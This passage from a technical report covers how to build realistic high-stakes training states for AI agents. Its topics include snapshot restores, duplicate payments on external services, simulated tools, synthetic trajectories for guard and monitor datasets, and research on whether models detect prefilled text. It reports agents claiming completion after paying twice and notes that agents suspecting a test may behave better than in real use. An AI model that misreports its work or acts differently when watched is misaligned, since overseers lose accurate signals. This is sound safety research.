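Grading mistakes would matter more in training than in forecasting. In a forecast, a grader that wrongly approves some bad responses makes the estimated rate of bad responses too low. In training, it rewards those responses, and the model learns to produce more of them. Grading a single response is also risky, because an agent could promise to check the folder and then delete it on the next step.

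The model should learn from its new response, not from the logged steps before it. When *Occamy-1.0* learns from example trajectories in one stage of its training, its developers keep the replayed history in the model's context but exclude it from the calculation that updates the model. Without that precaution, training on the disk-space log would also teach the model to write the sentence about the folder being abandoned.

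The trainer also has to set some logs aside for testing before training starts. Once the model has practised on a prefix, its behaviour there no longer predicts what it will do in new situations. Each log, along with any others from the same incident, has to be used only for training or only for testing. If a log were split by step, the two sets would overlap, because steps 38 and 40 of the same log involve the same folder.

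## External services that cannot be reset

A snapshot restores only what the trainer controls, so the email sent at step 25 stays in the owner's inbox. If the trainer starts 64 branches from step 40 and each one sends a reminder, the owner receives 64 real messages. Faster or more complete snapshots don't prevent this. Guo and colleagues compared four systems that save and restore sandboxes, including DeltaBox and E2B, and none of them covers the records that outside services keep.

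### What a restored agent finds

Suppose the agent reads its mail through the provider's website, and all 64 branches share one account. A branch that starts late opens the Sent folder and finds dozens of reminders that aren't in its own history. If the owner has answered one of them, every branch still running can read the answer, so those branches no longer face the unanswered question that made step 40 dangerous.

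A restored agent can repeat a payment that an earlier branch has already made. In the invoice example, the earlier branch has paid the supplier £48,000, but the restored agent's history ends just before that payment. If the agent presses Pay, the supplier is paid twice. If it checks the account first, it finds a payment it has no record of making and may reasonably decide that a colleague has settled the invoice. The episode then no longer tests whether the agent would check the account number.

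Many payment services prevent accidental repeats with an idempotency key, a unique code that the client attaches to a request. When a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without acting again. After a restore, the outcome depends on when the agent chose the key. If the key was already in the saved state, all 64 branches send the same one, and the bank pays once and returns 64 receipts. A branch that keeps the key but changes the amount may get an error instead. This happens under Stripe's rules in the simulated billing service that Li (2026) built to study repeated actions in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*. If the agent creates a new key after the restore, the bank treats the request as a new payment. Some interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the checkout protocol ACP requires one in its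 ordinary web interface but not in its version for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

A restore can also bring back expired logins and single-use approvals that an earlier branch has already used. A service that keeps a list of used approvals rejects the repeat, and the agent gets an error that nothing in its history explains. Other services check only whether an approval is genuine, so they accept it again. In a very small test, *ACRFence* found that a simulated service without a list accepted both reused approvals, while one with a list rejected every attempt.

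Services also limit how many requests an account can make. A limit of 100 a minute is plenty for one agent but not for 64, so a branch may get a rate-limit error after making only three requests. This affects careful branches most, because checking a hosted backup catalogue and writing to two people takes several requests, while deleting a folder on the server takes none.

A job that the agent has scheduled on an outside service also survives a restore. Suppose that at step 42 of the original run, the agent told a hosted backup service to purge old backups at midnight. The trainer then restores step 40 and starts a new branch, whose history doesn't include that request. The service still deletes the backups at midnight, so a scorer that checks whether they exist may penalize the new branch for a purge requested only in the original run.

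Other people also keep acting after a state is saved. An owner who receives twenty reminders may phone the administrator, who then cancels the whole task. Someone may also change a fact that the agent's history depends on. *Safe to Resume?* gives the example of an agent that has a saved list of current employees. One of them leaves, and the restored agent sends that person confidential documents. Words in a saved history can also change meaning when circumstances change. The same study found 1,357 phrases in agents' records that depended on outside circumstances, and the most common was "now".

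### How readily restored agents repeat themselves

ACRFence reports the most direct experiment. An agent built on Claude Code and running the open model Qwen3-32B had to make a transfer through a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their reference number. After the transfer had gone through, the researchers restored the agent to its state just before the transfer. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The bank's check didn't catch the repeats because the agent wrote a new reference each time. Ten trials with one model are few, but the result would probably hold elsewhere, because restoring the agent removes its only record of having paid.

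ACRFence also collected user complaints about repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n. We can't estimate from these complaints how often such effects occur.

*Safe to Resume?* gives a rate for ordinary tasks. The researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five frameworks. They found only 40 runs (2.3%) in which an outside effect had survived but the restored agent had lost its record of it. They attribute the low figure mainly to the tasks, most of which involved local files, databases or simulated households.

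They then built 96 tasks that did act on the outside world, through payments, messages and changes to online resources, and made each one fail between the action and the save. When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96, typically by repeating the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Changing the order of acting and saving therefore doesn't solve the problem. Because the failures were deliberate, these figures don't measure how often real systems fail this way. However, a trainer who branches from a moment before a payment creates the same mismatch between the saved state and the outside world every time.

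Research on this is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

### When checking first isn't enough

An agent could check for an existing payment before making one. Li tested how much this kind of check helps with a related problem, in which the agent has a record of sending a request but has received only a timeout or an error. He ran nine models through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services. In most episodes, he told the agent to perform each action exactly once.

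If the payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked first, and they duplicated the payment in 0.5% of episodes. If the request was still on its way when they checked, they duplicated the payment in 56%. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate on these late requests, at 25%.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve the second case. Suppose a payment request times out. It may have been lost, or it may be in a queue to go through in ten minutes. Until then, the agent sees a timeout and no payment on the statement in both cases. An agent that reliably finishes the task when the request is lost has to resend it. If it resends within ten minutes, it also resends when the first request is only delayed, and the company pays twice.

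Waiting longer works if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. When idempotency keys were available for every action and the software attached them automatically, it got 94% right in a minute and a half.

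A restored agent is in a worse position than Li's agents because it doesn't remember sending anything and has no particular reason to check. Li's 0.5% is therefore weak evidence about restored agents. But the proof matters to a trainer who wants to build a high-stakes state around a payment that has timed out. If the state includes no key and nobody to ask, a careful agent can still pay twice through bad luck, and the state has the same flaw as the folder with the wrong catalogue entry. Li's environment includes a simulated operator who can look up what happened and replies after 15 simulated minutes. In 84 of the episodes with late requests, the agent never sent the request again, and 99% of those episodes ended correctly.

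The scorer also needs to read the service's records, because in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### What can stand in for the real service

| Substitute | What it preserves | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy with its own database | The effects of the agent's actions, and a clean reset | Behaviour that nobody built into the copy |
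| Recorded responses | The real service's exact replies | The first request that isn't in the recording |
| Tool simulator | A plausible reply to almost any request | Keeping track of several changes |
| Read-only access | Real data | Any attempt to change something; data that has changed since the save |
| Held messages and payments | An untouched outside world | Any step that needs a real answer |
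| Compensating actions | The real service's behaviour | Actions with no true opposite; branches that run at the same time |

For a high-stakes state, a local copy is usually the best choice. The agent can actually delete, send or pay within it, and the trainer can restore its database together with the server. Two early examples are tau-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests using a shop's or airline's database, and AppWorld, the set of simulated apps described in the section on replay. Both score the agent by the state of the simulated world. OSWorld 2.0 and MobileGym are current examples.

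Copies tend to be tidier than the services they imitate, but Li's is deliberately untidy. Its search of sent mail is two minutes out of date, one social network has no way to list posts, and requests can arrive late or twice. A lagging search can mislead even a careful agent. Under the faults Li tested, the models duplicated 31% of actions that had no key and could be checked only against out-of-date information. When there was no way to check, they duplicated only 13%, because they usually asked the operator.

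Copies can also lose the detail in error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) built copies of 14 tools from the office suite Lark after studying how the real ones behaved, and compared the copies' replies with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Copies built from the documentation alone tended to return generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. The copies based on observed behavior scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity. In the disk-space task, the agent's only warning that a folder is under a legal hold might be an error message, and a copy that returns "request failed" would remove that warning.

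Making a copy for every branch also takes computing time and storage. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many database branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. Neon lets branches share unchanged data, much like the file layers described earlier, but *BranchBench* (2026) found that even one agent still pushes existing designs to their limits.

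#### Recordings, holds and undo

Recorded responses work well for the steps before the agent takes over. *AgentRewind* restores earlier tool results from its log instead of rerunning the calls, so returning to step 40 doesn't resend the email from step 25. *AgentSPEX* (2026), a language for writing agent workflows, can also load a chosen number of steps from a recording and then continue live. Once the agent takes over, the recording has no response for any new request it makes.

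*ACRFence* proposes extending the use of recordings further by having a language model compare each new request with those in the log. If the new request means the same as a logged one, the agent gets the recorded reply. If it differs, perhaps because the recipient has changed, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The paper includes tests of the problem but not of this remedy. A trainer would also have to judge how much harm a wrong match could do, since an agent that tried to pay £480,000 could receive the receipt for £48,000.

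Read-only access gives the agent real information without letting it make changes. But the information is from today, while the agent's history ends on the day of the save, so the owner's reply may already be in the mailbox. Reading can also mark a message as read or use up the request limit. And if the service blocks every change, the agent can't take the dangerous action, so the state no longer meets the first requirement for a high-stakes state.

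*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) suggests holding outgoing actions until the system decides which branch to keep, then releasing that branch's actions and discarding the rest. In training, all of them would be discarded. The agent gets a message saying that its email was sent, but the email never leaves the sandbox. This is enough for a reminder to an owner who never answers, but if the agent makes a payment and then looks for it on the statement, something must also update the statement.

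A compensating action cancels an earlier one, as a refund cancels a charge. Guo and colleagues record compensating actions as their agent works. When the agent changes a remote database, an intermediary saves the old contents of each affected row in the same transaction, and a rollback writes them back. Saving and restoring added 1–3% to the completion time across their system and database administration tasks. The method depends on the service offering a suitable way to undo each action, and some actions, such as sending an email that somebody has since read, cannot be undone.

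A refund also leaves traces on the bank statement, where the agent in the next branch finds a payment and a refund that are missing from its history. (Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged.) Compensation works for only one branch at a time on a shared account. If 64 branches run together, the agent in each can see the others' payments before the software reverses them.

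### Simulated tools, from ToolEmu onwards

A tool simulator is a language model that writes the result a tool call would have returned. It needs no account, server or database, which makes it attractive for testing dangerous actions. Such simulators have been used for risk testing since 2023, when Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu to look for risky behaviour in agents without building a working version of each tool.

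Later work has moved from testing agents to training them. *SynthTools* (2025) generates new tools and gives the simulator background data to infer the imaginary system's state. A second model checks the simulator's replies. *GTM* (2025) trains a fairly small simulator (1.5 billion parameters) on data covering more than 20,000 tools. *PhGPO* (2026) trains agents entirely on simulated tool results, partly to avoid outside effects and service outages. Its simulator receives only a shortened record of recent calls, so in a 40-step history, a simulator like this could no longer have the email from step 25.

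Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well language models track changes to a simulated system. They gave seven models the system's complete state, a tool call and the tool's source code. Each model had to write the tool's reply and list every resulting change to the state. An ordinary program supplied the correct answers for 400 such calls.

When a call changed nothing, the models left the state correct 97–100% of the time. They did much worse when it changed something. The results for one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, show the pattern:

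| Changes caused by the call | Reply exactly right | Resulting state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

In the disk-space task, the agent might move the old folder to another disk and get a confirmation even though the simulator failed to record the move. The next listing would then show the folder in its old place. The agent may move it again or delete what looks like a leftover copy, and the scorer may record a loss that the simulator caused.

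The test is strict, because one wrong value makes the whole state count as wrong. The main results also come from models with extended reasoning switched off. A small model that Liu, Hui and colleagues trained for the task got the state right more often than any of the seven models. But their models had the full state and the source code, while a simulator that works from a conversation log has to reconstruct both. A safer design keeps the state in an ordinary database or file system and uses the language model only for text, such as a colleague's reply.

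### OpenAI's test of simulated tools

Williams and colleagues had the same difficulty with coding agents in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which forecasts a new model's behaviour from old conversations. They couldn't rebuild every outside system that an agent had used, and they couldn't let an unreleased model act on live systems because it might cause the damage they were trying to predict. They therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools.

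The roughly 120,000 staff Codex trajectories in this test all came with the full state of the code, and Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original conversation.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result. The simulator can also reproduce a service failure from the original run, which is important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
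- **The codebase at the right commit.** A commit is a saved version of the code. The simulator has it in a container, along with any files that the version history didn't include, and can run commands there and return the real output if they don't need the network.
- **A database of past tool calls.** It holds calls and responses from other conversations, which show what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
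- **Read-only network access.** The simulator can look up what a real service would probably have returned.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared history followed by two versions of the final turn, one real and one produced by GPT-5.5 with simulated tools. They asked the judge to pick the real one. When the tools were simulated without the aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell the two apart. Each aid helped on its own, and their benefits appeared to add up.

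This large improvement doesn't show that a language model alone can imitate a computer, because the codebase was in a container and many of the "simulated" results may be real command output. The 11.6% is a better guide to what happens when the model has to invent every result.

The judge's score is also a limited measure of realism. No person took part in the comparison, and the judge and the simulator were based on the same model, so they may share blind spots. To make the judge harder to fool, Williams and colleagues ran eight rounds in which agents improved the simulator's instructions and then the judge's. This tuning shows that the simulator can match a judge that has adapted to it, but a different model or an experienced engineer might still notice something that both missed.

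An average close to 50% can also hide a small group of obvious failures. If the judge spotted the simulation every time in 1% of cases and guessed in the other 99%, the simulator would score 0.99 × 50% = 49.5%. High-stakes moments could easily make up less than 1% of ordinary coding work, so the simulator could fail at all of them with little effect on its score.

More importantly, a plausible result can be wrong. Suppose the disk-space agent queries a simulated backup catalogue about the old folder. The simulation could return "Last backup: yesterday", which looks as real as "no backup found". A judge who saw only the conversation would have no reason to reject it, even though it repeats the wrong catalogue entry described earlier.

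Williams and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier work with simulated tools, the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked occurred at rates similar to those in real internal use. This is stronger evidence than the judge's score because it concerns what the agent did. But a model continuing its own work will often make calls similar to those in the log, and the log helps the simulator most with such calls.

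Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original conversation is less useful once the new model takes a substantially different path. In a high-stakes state, the trainer hopes the model will do so. If the original agent deleted the folder without looking, the log contains no listing of its contents, no backup search and no second message to the owner. A copy of the server's disk can supply the listing, and a saved copy of the catalogue can supply the search results, but the owner's reply has to come from the trainer or the simulator.

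The experiment didn't involve training, either. An agent that practises against a simulator thousands of times could learn patterns in its responses. For example, if the simulator tends to confirm that a backup exists, the agent may learn to assume that backups exist.

A trainer could test whether the simulator affects the agent's decision by starting the same agent at step 40, in some runs with simulated tools and in others with a working copy of the services, and comparing how often it deletes the folder. The trainer would have to build the working copy for at least a few states, but if the rates are similar, that is some evidence for using the simulator in the other states.

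## Writing a synthetic action history

Restoring and replaying both need a run that reached the dangerous moment, and sometimes there isn't one. A company that has just deployed its agent has no logs, and even thousands of logs may not include a run where an agent came across an old folder holding the only copy of something. Other companies have the right logs but can't share them. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of trajectories for testing whether monitors detect agents' own mistakes, avoids this problem by taking failure patterns from safety audits of office agents and writing new trajectories around them. Its published data contains no internal logs.

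The trainer can do the same by writing the first 39 steps, or having a model write them, and presenting them to the agent as its own past. Most published methods for writing such a history come from work on guard models, which classify an agent's trajectory as safe or unsafe. Guard model developers also need many trajectories that lead up to a harmful action, and real ones are scarce.

### From a danger to a finished history

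For the disk-space task, the work goes like this:

1. Specify the danger and the step at which the agent meets it. Here the agent could delete the only copy of the customer records, and the choice comes at step 40.
2. Define the tools. The agent needs a command line and a mail account, and the command line must be able to delete the folder.
3. Write the actions for steps 1 to 39, including dull ones such as clearing caches.
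4. Produce a result for each action, either by inventing it or by running the action.
5. Review the history, and repair or reject it if it contradicts itself or never reaches the danger.
6. Cut it just before the decisive action, so that the agent's context ends with the result of step 39.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) chooses the danger first. Its software picks one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 kinds of failure and one of 10 kinds of harm, giving 1,120 possible combinations. In the folder example, these might be the agent's own faulty reasoning, an action taken without confirmation, and financial loss. The software also chooses whether the agent will handle the danger safely, and offers a selection from about 10,000 tools.

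A planning model then works out in free text how the danger could arise naturally, and turns this into a structured plan that lists the tools, the steps and the exact point where the danger enters. Other models write the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies in the planned order. If the danger comes from a tool, the model writing the replies inserts the harmful content at the planned step and invents ordinary replies at the other steps.

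With this method, the trainer knows where to cut the trajectory before it is written. But a plan that ends in disaster can distort the earlier steps, for example by making the agent suspiciously interested in one folder from the start. Another approach is to write a harmless trajectory first and insert the danger afterwards. *HINTBench* does this, as does Pre-Ex-Bench, an earlier data generator described in *TRACE* (2026). The insertion may clash with later steps, but this hardly matters because the trainer will cut those steps.

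*StepGuard* (2026) also plans the danger in advance, and it discards any plan that doesn't contain exactly one unsafe decision. After writing the unsafe trajectory, its software keeps everything before that decision and writes two other endings. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. Even a trainer who discards all the endings can use the second one to check the state, because if the writing model can't find a safe way to finish the task, the state may not offer one.

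### How JANUS divides the work

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the decision points after writing the trajectory. A manager model first assigns the preparatory work to other models. One writes the user's instruction, another describes the tools, and a third writes the criterion for telling safe behaviour from unsafe. If the danger is to come from outside content, such as an email, a fourth model decides how to plant it.

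An executor then plays the agent. It reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. A simulator generates each result from the tool's description, the call's arguments and everything that has happened so far, so no real tool runs.

Finally, a reviewer checks whether the trajectory fits the task, contains the intended risk and is complete. If it fails any check, the system tries again until a trajectory passes or the system reaches a retry limit. The manager can use the reviewer's comments to have the faulty parts rewritten.

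In the disk-space task, the executor might open the old folder at step 10, find the customer database and leave it alone for the rest of the episode. The reviewer should reject that trajectory because the risk never arises. Letting the executor choose its own steps makes them less contrived than a fixed plan would, but more attempts fail.

Xiong and colleagues split each accepted trajectory at its key decision points. GPT-5.5 labels what comes before each point and summarises what comes after, which gives 75,180 labelled prefixes:

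| Label | Prefixes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 34,100 | The task can go on without harm |
| Potentially unsafe | 22,415 | There is a real risk but no explicit harmful intent |
| Unsafe | 18,665 | The prefix already shows that harm will follow |

A trainer looking for starting points would probably want the middle group. The folder at step 40 belongs in that group because a careful agent can still save the records. In many of the unsafe prefixes, the agent or the user has already decided on something harmful.

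Cutting too early is also a mistake, because much of the evidence arrives late. Xiong and colleagues tested their guard on a benchmark of long computer tasks. The protected agent still went wrong in 49.8% of cases when the guard was given only the first quarter of each trajectory, compared with 7.5% when it was given the whole trajectory.

### How much survives review

*AgentDoG* uses ordinary software to check that every call in a generated trajectory names a real tool, has readable arguments of the right type, and appears in the right order. A language model then judges whether the trajectory matches its labels. In an unsafe trajectory, the agent's actions must show the failure, so a plan to cause harm isn't enough. About 52% of the generated trajectories pass.

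*StepGuard* reports separate pass rates for the two stages on a batch of 5,250 groups of trajectories. The software checks passed 96.2% of the groups. A language model then scored each remaining group from 0 to 3 on six questions, such as whether the tool results were plausible and whether the planned danger was really the unsafe step. To pass, a group needed at least 14 out of 18 points and no zeros. Of the groups scored, 32.3% passed, which left 1,630, or 31.0% of the original batch.

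Well-formed calls are evidently much easier to produce than a sensible story. At that pass rate, a trainer has to generate about 3.2 groups for each usable one. That is still far better than waiting for an event that happens once in 2,000 episodes. But the same model, GLM-5.1, wrote and scored the trajectories, so it may have missed faults that it tends to make.

Human checks are rarer. For the test set that accompanies *AgentDoG*, four models from different developers judged 500 trajectories and agreed on 273. People checked a fifth of those 273 and confirmed all the labels they checked, and two people reviewed each of the other 227. In *PASTABench* (2026), a test for safety monitors, a second model agreed with the first model's annotations 90.4% of the time. Both results concern the labels, and a correctly labeled trajectory can still contain inconsistencies, such as a file that changes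 size for no reason.

### Histories written for judges

Nearly all of these datasets train or test a model that reads about agents. The table also includes PolicyTraj-20K and *ATBench* (2026). *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a single model to write each complete trajectory in PolicyTraj-20K. *ATBench* is the enlarged version of AgentDoG's test set.

| Source | Amount of data | Reasons for rejection | Purpose |
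|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG* | Over 100,000 trajectories | Malformed calls, missing steps, wrong labels | Training a guard |
| Xiong and colleagues | 75,180 prefixes | Off task, no risk, incomplete | Training a guard |
| *StepGuard* | 10,815 records | Bad format, low audit score | Training a guard |
| Jiang and colleagues | Over 20,000 trajectories | Inconsistent tool use, unsupported labels, near-duplicates | Training a guard |
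| *ATBench* | 1,000 trajectories | Automatic filters and human audit | Testing guards |
| *PASTABench* | 1,139 trajectories | Invented tool use | Testing monitors |

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) is a partial exception. Its developers also built a lightweight simulated environment for training agents, and they use the guard to help score those agents. They trained the guard on only about 1,000 examples selected from a larger pool. The new guard did slightly better than the earlier AgentDoG of the same size on one benchmark and clearly better on another. This suggests that careful selection can matter more than volume, although the underlying model had also changed.

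A guard needs only enough text to reach the right verdict, and it can't run commands to check whether the text is true. An agent at step 40 can, so a trainer who borrows these methods has to hold the histories to a higher standard of accuracy.

Their content may also need changing. In StepGuard's data, 62.9% of the records involve hidden instructions in something the agent reads, but the disk-space scenario has no attacker. The agent-originated risks in JANUS fit that scenario better, since they include acting on unsupported assumptions and failing to ask for confirmation. ATBench's trajectories average only nine turns, so a 40-step history needs a longer plan with more routine work.

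The disposition of the model that writes the history also matters. *PASTABench* tells the model playing the agent to put efficiency before safety, and Xiong and colleagues use an "uncensored" model. Both choices make harmful behaviour easier to collect. However, if the trainer puts a careful agent at the end of such a history, the agent may notice that the earlier actions are more reckless than those it would probably have taken.

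### Three levels of grounding

A written history can be tied to a real machine loosely, closely or not at all.

| Level | Source of the results | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A language model | Results that contradict each other, with no machine to settle the matter |
| Written history over an edited server | The author, who then changes the server to match | An effect the author forgot to create |
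| Written actions run in a sandbox | The sandbox | Real results from actions that make little sense |

An action history written only as text is easy and safe to produce, and it is enough for training a guard model or for scoring an agent's next action without executing it. But it easily becomes generic. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *RSIBench-Data* that synthetic training data can collapse into simple examples detached from real tasks if it doesn't start from real code repositories.

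For the second level, the trainer goes through the history and edits the server to match every detail it mentions, including the modification times of the compressed logs. Each sentence about the server may require several edits.

At the third level, the author writes only the actions. Software runs them on a fresh server and records the results. This is like re-executing a log, except that no agent chose the steps. The author should see each real result before writing the next action. If a compression job frees far more space than expected, for example, the agent would reach its target at step 18 and have no reason to touch the folder.

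Running the actions takes one pass through 39 steps. The trainer can then save a snapshot and start any number of branches from it, so the setup adds little compute per attempt. This is usually the best choice for an episode that continues past step 40. No command will quickly produce a folder that nobody has touched for years, so the trainer has to create it, with its old dates, before step 1. The trainer also still needs a local copy of the mailbox.

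### Working backwards from a real repository

An author can also start from a real end state and invent the steps that might have led to it. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 300,000 GitHub repositories. A finished repository contains the code but little of the planning behind it, so the paper uses a language model to write a plausible history of an agent building it.

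The model receives the whole repository, including its file structure and a map of the dependencies between files. It writes a project brief and the order in which to create the files. Then, for each file, it writes a plan, calls to read other files, and a call to write the new one. Zeng and colleagues replace the invented contents of every read and write with the real file contents, so the history ends in a real repository even if the reasoning is odd.

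This grounds the files but not the steps that produced them. The model simulates the whole workflow without running it, and each file first appears in its final form, so the history lacks the drafts and failed tests that real development leaves behind.

Zeng and colleagues used the resulting 4 billion tokens for continued pretraining, an earlier and broader stage than training an agent on its own attempts. They chose that stage partly because the histories "inevitably contain noise and biases", which a large and varied mixture of data can absorb. They compared using the raw code with using the invented histories for 12% of the training mixture. The histories raised the score on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, from 34.76 to 36.59, and the average on a test of software-agent skills from 29.02 to 30.10. These gains are small, and the model learned from the histories but did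 not have to continue them.

For the disk-space task, the trainer could start with a copy of a real, cluttered server and list what the action history has to explain: three compressed logs, an empty cache, and a large old folder. The trainer then writes steps that account for each item. This takes fewer edits than inventing the server too, but the trainer still has to check that the steps would have produced exactly those files.

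### Three planted mistakes

The following is a shortened history for the disk-space server, written over an edited copy of the machine. It contains three deliberate mistakes.

| Step | Time | Action | Result in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Check free space | 12 GB free of 500 GB |
| 3 | 09:05 | Measure the largest folders | archive_old: 212 GB, last changed in 2021 |
| 12 | 09:14 | Delete the 9 GB package cache | Finished without errors |
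| 18 | 09:31 | Compress app.log, 24 GB | app.log.gz, 3 GB |
| 25 | 09:40 | Email the owner of archive_old | Message sent |
| 31 | 10:05 | Measure the largest folders again | archive_old: 121 GB, last changed in 2021 |
| 38 | 09:36 | Look for a reply | Nothing from the owner |
| 39 | 10:22 | Check free space | 42 GB free; the target is 100 GB |

The folder shrinks by 91 GB between steps 3 and 31, although nothing has modified it. A program can catch this by listing every fact in the history, such as a folder's size, and comparing each new value with the previous one for the same fact. It has to allow for actions that would change a fact. For example, the compressed log should shrink, and a log still in use should grow.

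At step 38, the agent looks for a reply four minutes before it sends the email. We can find this mistake by checking that no step has an earlier timestamp than the one before it. Without this check, the agent could reasonably conclude that it can't learn anything about the owner from the empty inbox.

The third mistake isn't visible in the table. In the history, step 12 deleted the cache, but the trainer forgot to delete it from the server. The numbers in the text are consistent, since 12 GB free at the start plus 9 from the cache and 21 from the log makes 42, but the real server has only 33 GB free. To catch this, a program has to test the effect of each command on the machine itself, in this case by checking that the cache is empty. It should also repeat the last free-space reading before the agent does.

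A format check alone would pass all three, because every call is valid. The guard-data pipelines go somewhat further. *HINTBench* filters out inconsistent states and broken dependencies. *StepGuard* labels each argument with its source, such as the user's request or the result of an earlier step, and confirms that the value came from there. On the disk-space server, that would catch an email to an address the agent had never seen.

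Running the written actions in a sandbox would have prevented the wrong size and the missing deletion, and the times would have been wrong only if someone had mishandled the clock. But none of these checks detects a history that is merely implausible, such as one in which 39 commands all work the first time.

### Who writes the agent's earlier thoughts

Agents often write some reasoning before each action, and the trainer has to decide what to do about it in the history.

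Including invented reasoning makes the record complete, but a writer who knows what the folder holds can easily reveal it. If the agent remarks at step 20 that the folder "might be important", the record contains a hint that a real agent might never have had. Calling the folder abandoned settles the question too early, as it did in the replayed log. *StepGuard* limits such leaks by writing each thought without access to the information about the risk. It then writes the action using the full plan, so the thought and the action may not quite match.

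Zeng and colleagues deliberately let the outcome shape the reasoning. They generate alternatives to each thought and keep a new one if it makes the real code more predictable. This helps explain finished software, but the same method would select the thoughts most likely to make an agent delete the folder if the trajectory ended that way.

Leaving the reasoning out avoids both problems and shortens the context, and the agent can still see its actions and their results. But if the agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in its context, a history without any looks unusual. Omitting the reasoning may also make the decision too easy. An agent that has treated a folder as rubbish for 20 steps has a reason to continue, which a bare list of commands leaves out.

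The trainer can instead have the model being trained write the reasoning. At each step, the model sees the history so far and the action the author has chosen, and explains why it would take that action. This puts the reasoning in the model's own words, but it takes 39 extra generations for each history, and the trainer may have to repeat them as training changes the model. The model also has to justify actions it didn't choose. If it keeps writing objections to an action, the trainer should probably change the action, because the model wouldn't have taken it. To save compute, the trainer can have the model write only the last few thoughts before step 40, which are likely to affect the decision most.

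The trainer should leave the written reasoning and actions out of the update, as with a replayed log, regardless of who writes the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues exclude only the tool results, because they want their model to learn the invented thoughts and actions.

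## How constructed histories lose realism, and how that is measured

A program can find contradictions like the three planted in the last section's history. But a history with no contradictions can still look artificial to the agent in three ways.

| Failure | Example at step 40 | Routes most prone to it |
|---|---|---|
| The world is implausible | All 39 commands worked the first time, and every file on the server has the same creation date | Writing; replay with simulated tools |
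| The situation looks like a test | The server holds little except a folder named only_copy_of_customer_records | Writing, though any route can have this problem because the trainer chose the moment for its danger |
| The past doesn't look like the model's own | The agent normally writes one short line before a command, but the history has a chatty paragraph before each | Writing; replay of another model's log |

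Restoring the model's own run is the safest way to keep a history realistic, but the result can still be unrealistic. A clock that jumps three weeks makes the world implausible, and a run saved early in training may no longer resemble what the model writes later.

The failures also have different effects. An implausible world can change which action is sensible. An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. An agent that doesn't recognise the history as its own may abandon the plan that gave it a reason to delete the folder.

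### Testing whether a model knows its own words

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the third failure. A prefill is text that someone else inserts as if the model had written it. The paper measures detection and resistance separately. Detection means that the model correctly identifies inserted text when asked, and resistance means that it turns away from the inserted text and back towards what it would normally say.

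The researchers used trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, because a well-trained model may object to harmful text no matter who wrote it. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions. Removing duplicates left 1,527, each with seven rewordings. The researchers kept a question for a model only if the model gave the same answer all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences to be included.

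The researchers then inserted text that argued for or against the model's usual choice, in one of three places:

- **In its reasoning.** The inserted passage stops mid-sentence and the model has to continue it.
- **At the start of its answer.** The model continues from an opening of about 25 words.
- **In an earlier turn.** The model sees a complete answer under its own name, and the user then asks for one final choice.

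The last of these is closest to a written agent history, because an agent at step 40 also starts a new turn after complete earlier ones.

Finally, they asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its preference:

| Place of insertion | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted without detecting it |
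|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the inserted reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models detected almost none of it.

These figures probably understate what the models can do. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 reason first, or explained how prefills work, its balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose from near chance to between 69% and 72%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inserted text the model disowns and the share of its own text it claims, so guessing gives 50%. When asked the most effective question, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the inserted reasoning. Some of the weak detectors also improved when the inserted text was strange enough. For example, Gemma 3 27B caught 96% of passages rewritten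 as internet baby talk.

### Style affects detection, and disagreement affects resistance

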